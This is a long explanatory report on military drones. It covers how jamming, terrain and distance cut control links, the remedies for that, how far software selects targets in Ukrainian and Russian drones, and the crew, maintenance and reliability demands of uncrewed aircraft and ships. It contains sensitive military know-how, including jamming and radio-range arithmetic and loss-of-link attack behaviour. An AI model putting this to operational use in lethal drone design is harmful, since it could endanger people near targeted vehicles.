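A pilot flies a small attack drone over two radio channels, one carrying commands and the other returning video. A pilot who loses the command channel can still watch but can't steer or call off the attack, while losing the video means the pilot can't see what the drone is about to hit. Satellite navigation uses a separate signal. A drone that loses that signal may drift off course, but the pilot can still stop the attack.

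### How jamming, terrain and distance cut the link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone's receiver uses. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a weak jammer near the drone can drown out a strong transmitter far away. If a pilot 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer 1 kilometre from it transmit with equal power, the noise arrives 100 times as strong as the commands. If the jammer is on the truck under attack, the ratio reaches about 10,000 when the drone is 100 metres away. Engineers can recover weak signals by hopping between frequencies or spreading the signal over many of them, but jamming from the target is strongest just before the drone hits.

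The Earth's curve and the terrain can cut the radio link between pilot and drone without any jammer. Over flat ground, two radios can communicate across at most about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are their antenna heights in metres. A pilot with a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 200 metres from about 71 kilometres away. If the drone dives to 2 metres, the range falls to 19 kilometres. If the same pilot were 30 kilometres from the target, the video would cut out about 17 metres above the ground, or sooner if a hill or a row of trees were in the way.

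Jammers cover only some frequencies and a limited area, and can't run around the clock, according to George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 report. An officer in Ukraine's Azov corps estimates in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that electronic warfare makes up about 10% of efforts to counter drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones, and soldiers with shotguns every 50 metres along important roads.

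That figure doesn't show what share of drones lose their links. It also comes from an officer whose unit uses some communication systems that he believes the Russians don't yet know about. He expects such advantages to be brief, since the Russians may jam a whole set of working frequencies within a month.

### Ways to keep a person connected

A fibre-optic cable, which the drone unrolls behind it in flight, keeps the pilot in full control because a jammer can't affect the light inside. The pilot can still change targets or turn away in the last second. But the spool takes up weight that could have carried explosives or a battery, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can fly.

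Relays extend a radio link around obstacles and over the horizon. According to Barros's institute, ISW, Russian developers have presented a "mothership" drone, the RD-8, which carries two small attack drones and reportedly works at distances of up to 150 kilometres through radio, Starlink or mobile networks. Ukraine uses heavy multicopters as both carriers and relays. But if the enemy shoots down a relay, every drone that depends on it loses contact with its pilot.

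A satellite link lets operators control drones from even farther away. The Azov officer's unit fitted Starlink terminals to cheap fixed-wing drones and modified their engines, which raised their range from 50 kilometres to as much as 250. An operator can then approve a strike on a truck far beyond the reach of any ground antenna. The signal may still drop in a sharp turn or steep dive, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment whose comments 24 Канал took from Business Insider.

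The other two remedies let the drone attack without a link. Terminal guidance finishes an attack on a target the operator has already chosen, whereas onboard selection also lets the software choose the target.

| Remedy | Control a person keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Choosing, changing and aborting until impact | Length, weight and breakage |
| Relay drone or satellite | The same, while the connection lasts | Loss of the relay, or of signal in a dive |
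| Terminal guidance | Choosing the individual target | No abort after the link fails |
| Onboard selection | Choosing the area, time and kind of target | Nobody approves the individual target |

A force can combine a satellite link with terminal guidance. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Azov flies, can travel on the link and then use terminal guidance in its dive.

### What terminal guidance adds to the hit rate

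Terminal guidance steers the drone during the last part of its flight, where the radio link fails most often. The software stores the appearance of the marked truck, finds it again in each new video frame and steers to keep it centred. It can do this without classifying the object as a truck. Ukrainian companies sell modules, such as The Fourth Law's TFL-1, that add this function to many kinds of drone.

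CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, which it takes to include the automated last approach, raised the share of strikes that succeed from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. Crews could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These drone counts are consistent with the success rates, since a crew needs about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and between one and two at 75%. However, CSIS also describes the gain as three to four times, and its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8.

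The figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and they describe the war up to about the end of 2024. Manufacturers have an interest in reporting large improvements. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of defeating jammers from the effect of helping unskilled pilots. A strike may also count as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The improvement is easy to believe, but its size is uncertain.

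Some evidence also comes from the Russian side. According to Modern Ghana, a Russian Telegram channel that takes apart Ukrainian drones put the Hornet's success rate above 80%. Russian volunteers who studied a downed Hornet also criticized the designers of Russian jammers for not admitting failure. The channel and the volunteers may also exaggerate to shock their own army into action, but they have no reason to advertise an American product. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a separate Russian interception that shows a small drone keeping its lock and flying on after its signal fails.

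Terminal guidance was rare when CSIS gathered its figures. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that small piloted drones received the software on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range drones in 2026. Axe quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025 "a bit disillusioned" by jamming, and argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem.

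Operators had already picked the target in the attacks that would have failed without terminal guidance. The improved hit rate is therefore a good argument for letting software steer, but very little support for letting it choose targets.

### Seventeen seconds without a pilot

A drone flying at 30 metres a second that loses its link 500 metres from a truck takes about 17 seconds to reach it (500 ÷ 30), and nobody can call it back during that time. In those 17 seconds, the driver could get out or someone could climb in. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 23 metres in that time, and a truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 230.

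A commander can estimate those risks from what the operator saw just before the link failed. Little is likely to change in 17 seconds on an empty road, but a lot could change outside a market. Even with a working link, a pilot couldn't react to everything, because by the last second or two the drone is too close to turn away.

The interval grows with the distance at which the software can lock on. From 2 kilometres, the best case according to CSIS, the same drone would fly for 67 seconds, long enough for someone to walk more than 90 metres to the truck. A Hornet at its reported attack speed of 200 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in 36 seconds and the last 500 metres in 9. A faster drone leaves less time for an approval to go out of date, but also less time for the pilot to abort while the link still works.

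When a drone searches alone for half an hour before attacking, its last human instruction may be that old, and nobody has looked at the particular vehicle it targets.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

Engineers and commanders have to decide in advance how a drone will behave without its operator. They have four basic choices.

- Return: the drone flies home or to a landing point. This saves the drone but brings explosives back towards its crew, and may lead the enemy to them.
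- Wait: it circles, or climbs to restore the line of sight. Climbing often works against terrain and less often against a strong jammer, and either way uses up the battery.
- Abort: it breaks off, and lands or destroys itself somewhere people have judged safe.
- Continue: it keeps flying towards a marked target, towards fixed coordinates, or into an area where it will search for targets.

The last choice covers very different degrees of human control. According to 24 Канал, Ukrainian drones hidden in trucks reached Russian air bases in June 2025, lost their signal, then followed their programmed routes and hit the targets people had assigned. If a drone instead searches for a target after losing its signal, no person has decided what it will attack.

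A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground under its camera with stored images. The Molfar Intelligence Institute notes that American Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s, and that a computer the size of a credit card can now do it. A drone can therefore find its way to an area without a communications link or software that selects targets.

Always aborting when jammed would be the safest rule for civilians nearby, but it would let a jammer protect a target almost completely. An enemy who learned of the rule would put a jammer on every truck. Letting the drone continue only to a target the operator has already marked removes much of that advantage and keeps the choice of target with a human. If no one has marked a target, the drone can return, wait or abort, and the force loses an opportunity. Aborting wastes little money, since a Hornet costs about $6,000, but it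 may endanger soldiers who later face whatever the truck was carrying.

### Sixty-seven seconds to defend a ship

A missile flying at 300 metres a second that a ship detects 20 kilometres away will arrive in about 67 seconds, but the crew has less time than that to decide. To stop it 5 kilometres out, they must fire within about 42 seconds, because the missile reaches that point in 50 seconds and an interceptor averaging 600 metres a second needs about 8 to get there.

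A trained crew can approve one shot in the 42 seconds available. If six missiles arrive together and one officer must approve each shot, the officer has 7 seconds per missile. If a single missile flies at 900 metres a second, the total time available falls to about 8 seconds, which leaves no time for a second attempt. In either case, a ship that waits for individual approvals may sink while a request is still pending.

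This is a strong argument for automatic defence with a supervisor. The crew choose when to switch the system on, and the off switch is wired inside the ship, where a jammer can't reach it. Supervision is still imperfect, because people who must approve a shot within seconds have little time to notice a mistake, as was the case for the Patriot crews in 2003.

The same figures don't justify letting a drone hunt trucks without approval. If the ship's gun holds fire, the missile hits the ship, but a drone that holds fire only lets a truck through, and the force can usually send another drone. The ship's crew can't choose when the missile comes, whereas the drone's operators can often wait for a better link or a clearer road. A missile is also much less likely than a truck to be mistaken for something civilian.

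Some attacks do have a deadline. When a rocket launcher is about to fire at a city, people die if the attack on it is delayed, as they do on the ship. That supports faster approval, and perhaps an exception for identified launchers in a small area where no communications link will work, but not an exception for all wheeled vehicles.

### Ten thousand Hornets

The Hornet is the best test of these distinctions because Ukraine uses so many Hornets. It has a polystyrene body, a 2-metre wingspan and a 4.5-kilogram payload. The American company Perennial Autonomy makes it, with backing from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

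In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who told Janes on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The source is anonymous and may well want the campaign to look large. "AI guidance and targeting" could mean anything from steering towards a truck that an operator has marked to choosing which truck to hit.

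Barros says a Hornet's guidance lets it "independently select its target" even without a connection to the pilot. He adds that the exact role of AI remains unclear. Perennial Autonomy wouldn't discuss the piloting system with France 24.

The Azov officer, speaking to TWZ, agreed that a Hornet in autonomous mode can recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved. But he said his unit's policy leaves the decision "exclusively" to the operator, because they don't want to rely too much on AI. Zhluktenko also says that the operator makes the final choice. The German newspaper BILD, cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine deploys ex-Google CEO-backed AI Hornet drones against Russian logistics*, describes software that highlights and ranks vehicles before an operator approves one over Starlink.

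These accounts are compatible, because Barros describes what the drone can do and the soldiers say how they use it. The soldiers have a reason to stress human approval, since Ukraine's rules require it. The officer was also less absolute a moment earlier, when he said that a person "usually" takes the final decision and that the whole process can run without one "if necessary". At 110 flights a day, "usually" could allow many exceptions. If 1% of 10,000 Hornets attacked without approval, there would be 100 such attacks, and nobody outside the units could count them.

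Ukraine's defence ministry has been vaguer about who approves targets. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, the ministry explains that an operator flies the drone to a target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation, recognise and mark military equipment, and guide the dive. In that account, the ministry does not say whether an operator confirms the marked vehicle.

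Russian claims about the Hornet need the most caution. In July, the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told state media that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to software, which might hit a bus full of children (Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). In October he said that the Hornet had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both claims suit Moscow, because the first makes the weapon look criminal and the second makes it look primitive. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a preset algorithm can select a target.

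### Russia's V2U and the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russian forces were then using on the Sumy front. It said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets with AI (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency had wreckage to examine, which is good evidence of what the drone carries. But it published details of the parts to expose their suppliers, which gave it a reason to make the weapon sound important.

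A capable computer doesn't prove that the drone chooses targets well, or that it chooses them at all in every attack. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) includes the caveat "if these reports are true". Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* suggests that such software could readily recognise tanks and howitzers, which look distinctive on a battlefield, but notes that both armies also travel in civilian vehicles.

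Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, has since made a stronger claim. He said in September that the V2U and a new version of the Molniya are autonomous, that Russian software can recognise a soldier by his weapon, and that Ukraine doesn't yet use such technology at scale. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, presented this as an admission that Ukraine had fallen behind. It isn't quite an admission against interest, because officials sometimes say such things when they want money for their own programmes.

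The evidence is better for the Molniya drone that killed three people at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer containing terrain images for navigation and code that showed which objects the software was trained to attack, including propane tanks. The drone had no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

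A missing antenna shows that nobody could approve the final target during the flight, but not that the software selected it, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code is the more important evidence, but outsiders have only the Ukrainian account of it. Reporters photographed the same kind of computer in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what it was.

People still made the most important decision in this attack. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular filling station, and the software most likely chose a propane tank there, though the drone crashed into a wall instead. By the Pentagon's test, the operators arguably selected the target and the software only chose which part to hit. "Guided entirely by AI" is therefore true of the flight but misleading about the decision to attack a civilian filling station. The drone operated without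 approval because the Russians had built it with no way to receive any, not because of jamming.

Russia may have a practical reason for this design. The Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that a force without a satellite network like Starlink or a complex chain of relays can strike targets deep in the rear only if it already knows their coordinates. To hit moving vehicles there, it needs weapons that can find them on their own. This need explains Russia's interest better than a general preference for autonomy does, and it suggests that the state of a country's communications may affect its policy as much as its ethics do.

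Other countries are testing similar functions. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on fully autonomous operation. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map people had drawn.

### The test near Bakhmut

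The test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed in June 2026 went further than any of these uses, if it happened as he described. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts that the crews cut the link to the ten quadcopters themselves when they switched on what he called "Terminator mode", rather than losing it to jamming.

The account comes from one man in the industry, Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only at the last step. He therefore gains if people think such drones work. But he admitted to a test that the rules would now forbid, and the result he claimed was modest.

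Even that result is partly an inference from what piloted drones showed afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Without video from the attack, investigators would struggle to learn whether any soldier the drones hit was already wounded or surrendering, or to rule out another cause of death. A drone could store its own video, but its explosion usually destroys the recording.

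### What counts as fully autonomous

Much of the confusion comes from using "fully autonomous" for different levels of autonomy. CSIS writes that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and, in the next sentence, calls the V2U fully autonomous. Both can be true only if "fully autonomous" means less than "end-to-end". The V2U may well meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon and still fall short of CSIS's higher standard.

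| System | What people choose | What the software chooses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | The individual target | How to steer to it | Users, makers and intercepted video |
| Hornet with operator approval | The individual target, from those the software marks | Which vehicles to propose | Azov officer, Zhluktenko and BILD |
| Hornet in autonomous mode | Road or area, and kind of target | The individual vehicle | Azov officer and Barros, on capability only |
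| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | The filling station | The object to hit there | Wreckage and code, as Ukrainian officials describe them |
| V2U | Probably an area and kinds of target | The individual target | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Bakhmut quadcopters | Place and time | Everything they attacked | Kokhanovskyy |

The Hornet appears twice because the same drone can be used with or without human approval of each strike. Under a treaty definition based on capability, it would count as autonomous even if operators approved every strike. Whether people still control attacks depends on which mode the crews use, and the best public evidence of that is the crews' own accounts.

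### When losing the link forces a choice

Nobody has published how often a broken link forces a military to either call off an attack or let the machine choose the target. This happens only when people haven't identified the target before the link fails, no cable, relay or satellite can restore contact in time, and the attack can't wait.

In an invented example of 100 attack flights, half go to depots, bridges and other fixed targets that people approved before launch, so losing the link changes little about who chose the targets. The other 50 search for moving vehicles. If a satellite link holds on 40 of those until the operator has marked a truck, terminal guidance can finish the attack. On the remaining 10, the force must either abandon the attack or let software pick the target. A force with no relays or satellites might face that choice on nearly all 50.

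The Ukrainian evidence suggests that the first situation is closer to the truth for a force with good communications. Azov hunts trucks up to 250 kilometres away and says an operator still approves the strikes. For Russian drones without antennas, the choice arises on every flight that looks for a moving target. In both cases, the share of flights on which it arises depends partly on what the force buys, and spending on relays reduces it. The share also depends on the enemy. If a drone army relies on one satellite service, an enemy that disrupts the service could cut off operator approval everywhere at once.

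On flights that do face this choice, a commander can partly avoid it by approving a fallback target in advance. If the drone loses contact before anyone has marked a truck, the truck escapes, but the drone could still attack a fuel depot that lawyers and analysts checked that morning.

Approval before the link fails is enough when a person has identified the particular target, the facts are unlikely to change before impact, and the software stays on that target. A gap of a minute before impact may be fine for a tank in an open field, but 17 seconds may be too long for a truck near a village. In that case the crew should keep the link by using a cable or a relay, or postpone the strike. The software also has to abort if it loses the object it was tracking, because a drone that switches to the next truck when the first drives under a bridge is attacking a target nobody approved.

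## What people do to keep uncrewed weapons working

"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board. If a drone's radio link breaks, its operator can no longer control the attack, but people still had to build the drone, charge its battery and drive it to the front. How much work people must do, and who does it, depends largely on whether the weapon is meant to come back.

### A small explosive drone

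A first-person-view drone starts as a frame, four motors, a flight computer, a camera, radios and a battery. Factory workers assemble and test it, and drivers deliver it with hundreds of others to a unit's workshop. Technicians there set the radio frequencies, install the latest software and charge the battery, and an engineer attaches the explosive. CSIS notes that crews can turn the same airframe into a bomber, a reconnaissance drone or a radio relay by fitting different equipment, so the engineer in effect finishes the design. Somebody then carries the drone to a launch point, arms it and moves away.

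CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike, but this figure leaves out the drivers, workshop staff and factory workers earlier in the chain.

Supply takes most of the effort because the drone destroys itself. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. If the number is 300,000 and a van holds 100 boxed drones, drivers would have to make 100 deliveries a day, some on roads that the enemy watches with drones.

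Charging the drones takes little electricity. A battery for a drone of this kind holds roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so charging 1,000 of them takes about 200 kilowatt-hours, which a 10-kilowatt generator produces in 20 hours. Supplying the batteries is harder than charging them. Each one explodes with its drone after a charge or two, so this army needs 300,000 new packs a month.

Repair hardly matters by comparison, because a drone that will fly once for 20 minutes gets no servicing. A technician may still replace a bad motor before launch or strip a faulty drone for parts.

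Software has already reduced this work. CSIS reports that crews using drones with automated navigation need one or two per target instead of eight or nine, which would let a force hit the same number of targets while building, charging and carrying far fewer drones. CSIS also found that soldiers learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day, far less time than they needed to learn to fly by hand.

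### A Reaper patrol

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large American drone that carries missiles, can fly for more than a day and lands on a runway. Staffing is usually counted per patrol, which means keeping one aircraft over an area around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* put the number at about 170 people for the Reaper or its smaller predecessor, the Predator. The larger Global Hawk, an unarmed spy drone, needed about 260, including about 160 to analyse its images. In 2016, when the U.S. Air Force was flying 60 Predator and Reaper patrols, the work involved people from more than 30 career fields. At 170 people each, those patrols would have taken about 10,000 people.

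A chart in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) gives the number of people in each role. The total is 212, more than the Air Force's figure, perhaps because the two sources count support staff differently.

| Role in a 24-hour patrol | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis crews | 30 |
| Pilots and sensor operators | 28 |
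| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |

The chart shows how little of the labour goes into flying, although it is old and software can now watch much of the video. Replacing every pilot and sensor operator with software would cut the staff by 13% and leave 184 people, including almost three mechanics for every person replaced.

Mechanics inspect the aircraft, fuel it, attach the missiles and start the engine. Lieutenant General James Slife, who then led the Air Force's special operations command, complained that the Reaper needs one ground crew for take-off and landing and another for a mobile air conditioner, as AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* reported.

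Automation has changed the take-off and landing crew most. Pilots in the United States used to control the Reaper by satellite during the mission, but the signal's delay made landing by hand too risky. The Air Force therefore sent a second set of pilots, with their own cockpit and antennas, to the airfield overseas. Munguia, in *SLR*, describes an autopilot that replaces these pilots, taking off and landing while a distant crew supervises by satellite. Maintenance staff at the airfield use a portable control station to start the aircraft, then hand it over.

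Taking off and landing by satellite removes the forward pilots and their equipment. People still have to refuel and rearm the aircraft, though the Air Force hopes a smaller team can do both jobs. *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an exercise in which students from a base in New Mexico landed two Reapers in North Dakota. The autopilot still required a distant human crew to keep the flight safe.

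### When a reusable aircraft stops coming back

Suppose a force wants to hit 1,000 vehicles. If it uses small explosive drones and needs an average of 1.5 per target, it will use up 1,500 drones but need almost no mechanics. If it uses a reusable aircraft that carries four missiles, and every missile hits, it needs 250 flights. It loses fewer airframes this way, but it still uses up 1,000 missiles, and mechanics have to prepare and inspect the aircraft 250 times.

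Reusable aircraft reduce the number of airframes a force needs only if they survive to land. If the enemy shoots down one aircraft in every 1,000 flights, the force will probably complete 250 flights without a loss. If the enemy shoots down one in every 50, the force will lose about five. At that rate, an airframe that can fly 2,000 missions with careful maintenance is a poor investment, because the average one will last for 50.

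The Reaper has moved towards the second case. Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026) relayed a report that the US had lost a quarter of its Reaper fleet by August, and that the campaign was using up drones, cruise missiles and interceptors faster than industry could replace them. According to Novelly's *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (2026), the Air Force responded by speeding up a cheaper successor, the Massed Modular Aircraft, with a planned airframe cost of $10 million before sensors. Stassis's *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (2026) reported that some lawmakers would rather stop the Air Force from retiring its remaining Reapers.

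Ground robots are meant to be reusable, but crews have to replace the ones they can't recover. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and small flying drones and no infantry. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, all under remote control. CSIS writes that the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines, where soldiers could recharge, reload and repair them. A broken track is easy to fix in a workshop, but if it breaks in front of the trenches, a soldier has to risk his life to fix it, another robot has to tow the machine home, or the crew has to abandon it.

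Commercial docking stations can already recharge small reconnaissance drones without anyone present, and some can also swap the batteries. They suit drones that fly the same short route all day. They don't reload ammunition, and people still have to repair them.

### A ship with nobody to mend it

Sailors on an ordinary warship repair it all the time. They change filters, tighten fittings, pump out leaked water and restart equipment that has tripped. If nobody is aboard, the parts have to last until the ship reaches port.

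DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a ship to find out whether a vessel can keep working without people aboard. The USX-1 Defiant, built under the No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme, is 180 feet long and weighs 240 metric tons unladen. It has no bunks, galley or passageways. According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, its designers meant it to operate for up to a year without human intervention. DARPA calls reliability without people aboard "the new hardest problem". The designers also simplified the hull so that yards that normally look after yachts and tugs could maintain it.

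Refuelling at sea can be partly automated. Usually, sailors on the receiving ship catch a line, haul in the hose and connect it. In a December 2024 test between two other uncrewed vessels, Ranger and Mariner, equipment on the receiving vessel did this work. People were aboard both vessels, but DARPA says none worked on the receiving side. In September 2025, the team repeated the transfer with nobody aboard Defiant, pumping water instead of fuel. Both tests relied on people on the supplying side. The system resembles the normal procedure so that tanker crews needn't learn a new one.

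The US Navy has since refuelled Seahawk, an older uncrewed vessel, from the tanker USNS Guadalupe off California. Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* (2026) doesn't mention whether anyone was on Seahawk to take the hose. Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the group developing these vessels, said Seahawk has to keep up with an aircraft carrier's escorts and "can't be an anchor". He expects up to 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels and thousands of smaller ones in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, which would give each tanker crew many more vessels to refuel.

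The Navy's uncrewed vessel squadron has 145 sailors (Davidson, 2026, *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award*). It has worked with at least four medium vessels: Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger and Mariner. If it looked after only those four, it would have about 36 sailors per vessel. Many of the sailors test new software and equipment, so the ratio may fall as the fleet grows. One of the squadron's divisions also supported Defiant's sea trials (Davidson, 2026, *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour*).

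Navy leaders Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told senators that uncrewed vessels will go through the same cycle of maintenance, training, certification and deployment as the rest of the fleet. They want weapons and sensors to come in standard shipping containers, which dockworkers can load quickly. They are also considering contracts under which a company owns and operates the vessels. The mechanics would then be company employees, so counting only sailors would understate the labour the vessels need.

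### Two formulas for endurance

Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures (MTBF). A ship that breaks down on average once every 60 days of running has an MTBF of 60 days.

The first formula gives availability, the share of time that a machine is fit for use:

Availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + mean repair time)

If the ship runs for 60 days and then takes 15 days to repair, it is available for 60 of every 75 days, or 80% of the time. If better spare parts cut the repair to 5 days, availability rises to 92%. If a tug has to bring the ship home first and the whole job takes 30 days, availability falls to 67%.

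Large drones have had availability at the lower end of that range. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years* reported that 64.59% of Global Hawks were "mission capable" in the 2024 financial year, up from 50% a year earlier. An aircraft counts if it can do at least one of its main missions. The Air Force's calculation now also allows for spare parts and trained staff, so the rate isn't exactly the availability in the earlier formula. At that rate, the Air Force would need about 16 Global Hawks to have 10 ready. The average for all its aircraft types, nearly all with crews on board, was 67.15%, so removing the pilot hadn't made the Global Hawk much easier to keep ready.

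The second formula gives the chance that a machine runs for a time t without a failure that ends its mission:

Chance of lasting = exp(−t ÷ MTBF)

The ship with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 60 days has roughly a 1 in 60 chance of breaking down on any given day. Its chance of running without a breakdown is e^(−30/60), or 61%, over 30 days and e^(−90/60), or 22%, over 90 days.

| MTBF | Lasts 5 days | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 90 days | Lasts a year |
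|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 92% | 61% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 180 days | 97% | 85% | 61% | 13% |
| 3 years | 99.5% | 97% | 92% | 72% |

Repair time appears only in the first formula. Good mechanics in port can raise the ship's availability from 80% to 92%, but its chance of lasting 90 days at sea stays at 22%. A crew would raise that chance, because sailors can fix many mission-ending failures in an afternoon. Without a crew, the builder has to use better parts to get the same endurance, and the price rises steeply. The ship needs an MTBF of about 2.3 years for a 90% chance of lasting 90 days, and about 9.5 years for the same chance of lasting a year.

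Those figures are demanding because they apply to the whole ship. If a ship has ten essential systems and each fails on average every 600 days, one of them will fail about every 60 days.

Spare equipment helps only if the ship can manage without what it has lost. Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026) describes a plan to test four 200-kilowatt generators on Defiant, chosen partly because nobody can service them on board. If each had a mean time between failures of 60 days, an invented figure, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was still running after 90 days, but only a 4% chance that at least three were. Carrying four would therefore greatly help a ship that can get home on one generator but add almost nothing if it needs three. Bad fuel could also stop all four at once.

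The second formula treats the risk of failure as the same every day. Real machines have more faults when they are new and again when their parts wear out. A clogged filter or a fouled hull gets worse every week, so the formula may well understate the risk of failure on a long voyage.

### What the sea trials have shown

Congress required the Navy to run engines for 720 hours, or 30 days, before it began developing large uncrewed vessels. In December 2023, the U.S. Navy (2023) announced that a diesel generator had run for that long without human intervention. The Navy later finished the last of these tests, on an engine system for the shipbuilder Austal USA.

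If an engine runs for 30 days without a failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its mean time between failures (MTBF) is longer than 10 days. The arithmetic is the same as for error-free trials of recognition software. To show an MTBF of 60 days, testers would need 180 days of running without a failure, for instance 30 days from each of six identical engines. The Navy tested several different designs, so it can't simply add their hours together.

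The same caution applies to the most impressive recent result. *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Navy gave the shipbuilder Saronic a production contract for its vessel Marauder, which the company says completed more than 140 test scenarios in eight days of continuous running without a failure. The scenarios included following other ships without radar, which is good evidence about navigation. But for the engines and pumps, the scenarios amount to one eight-day trial, which by itself would rule out only a mean time between failures shorter than about three days.

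The Navy may not yet need a ship that can wait off a coast for three months, since its published requirement covers only an ocean crossing. It asked companies for a vessel that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with up to 25 metric tons of cargo, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare*. That voyage takes 100 hours, and a ship with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 60 days would complete it without a serious failure 93% of the time.

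ON&T's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*, an account from the uncrewed vessels' maker, Leidos, reports that Sea Hunter sailed autonomously more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego after this year's RIMPAC naval exercise, and that Seahawk deployed with a carrier group. Schuler reports that in July American forces used three smaller boats, Saronic's 24-foot Corsairs, in strikes on Iranian naval facilities at Bandar Abbas.

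Defiant has had more trouble. In September 2025 it covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, from Washington state to California, and later that month it covered another 1,000. Engineers then spent the winter modifying it to improve its reliability. It returned to the water in February 2026, and in late March DARPA was still running acceptance trials on improved navigation and machinery software. In November, the company Arc announced that it would supply a new electrical system that can detect and correct some of its own faults. The system can also start the high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to take a technician. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives the ship's endurance as up to 90 days, while DARPA's description gives a year. The longest passage for which DARPA has published a duration lasted five days, so there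 is little evidence for either figure.

The programme's purpose was to discover what breaks, so this isn't a failure. It does suggest that the Navy will send uncrewed ships on voyages of days or weeks well before it can send them for months.

Funding and management problems have also slowed progress. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, is a public version of a secret report from March 2025. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and found that the Navy had worked on uncrewed systems for decades with limited success in setting up programmes to buy them. Leaders kept changing, and uncrewed vessels had to compete for funds with traditional ships and submarines. Later in 2025, the Navy put one executive in charge of most of these purchases. The auditors published no failure or repair rates, which would be the most useful figures for judging endurance.

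### Motors, batteries, magnets and chips

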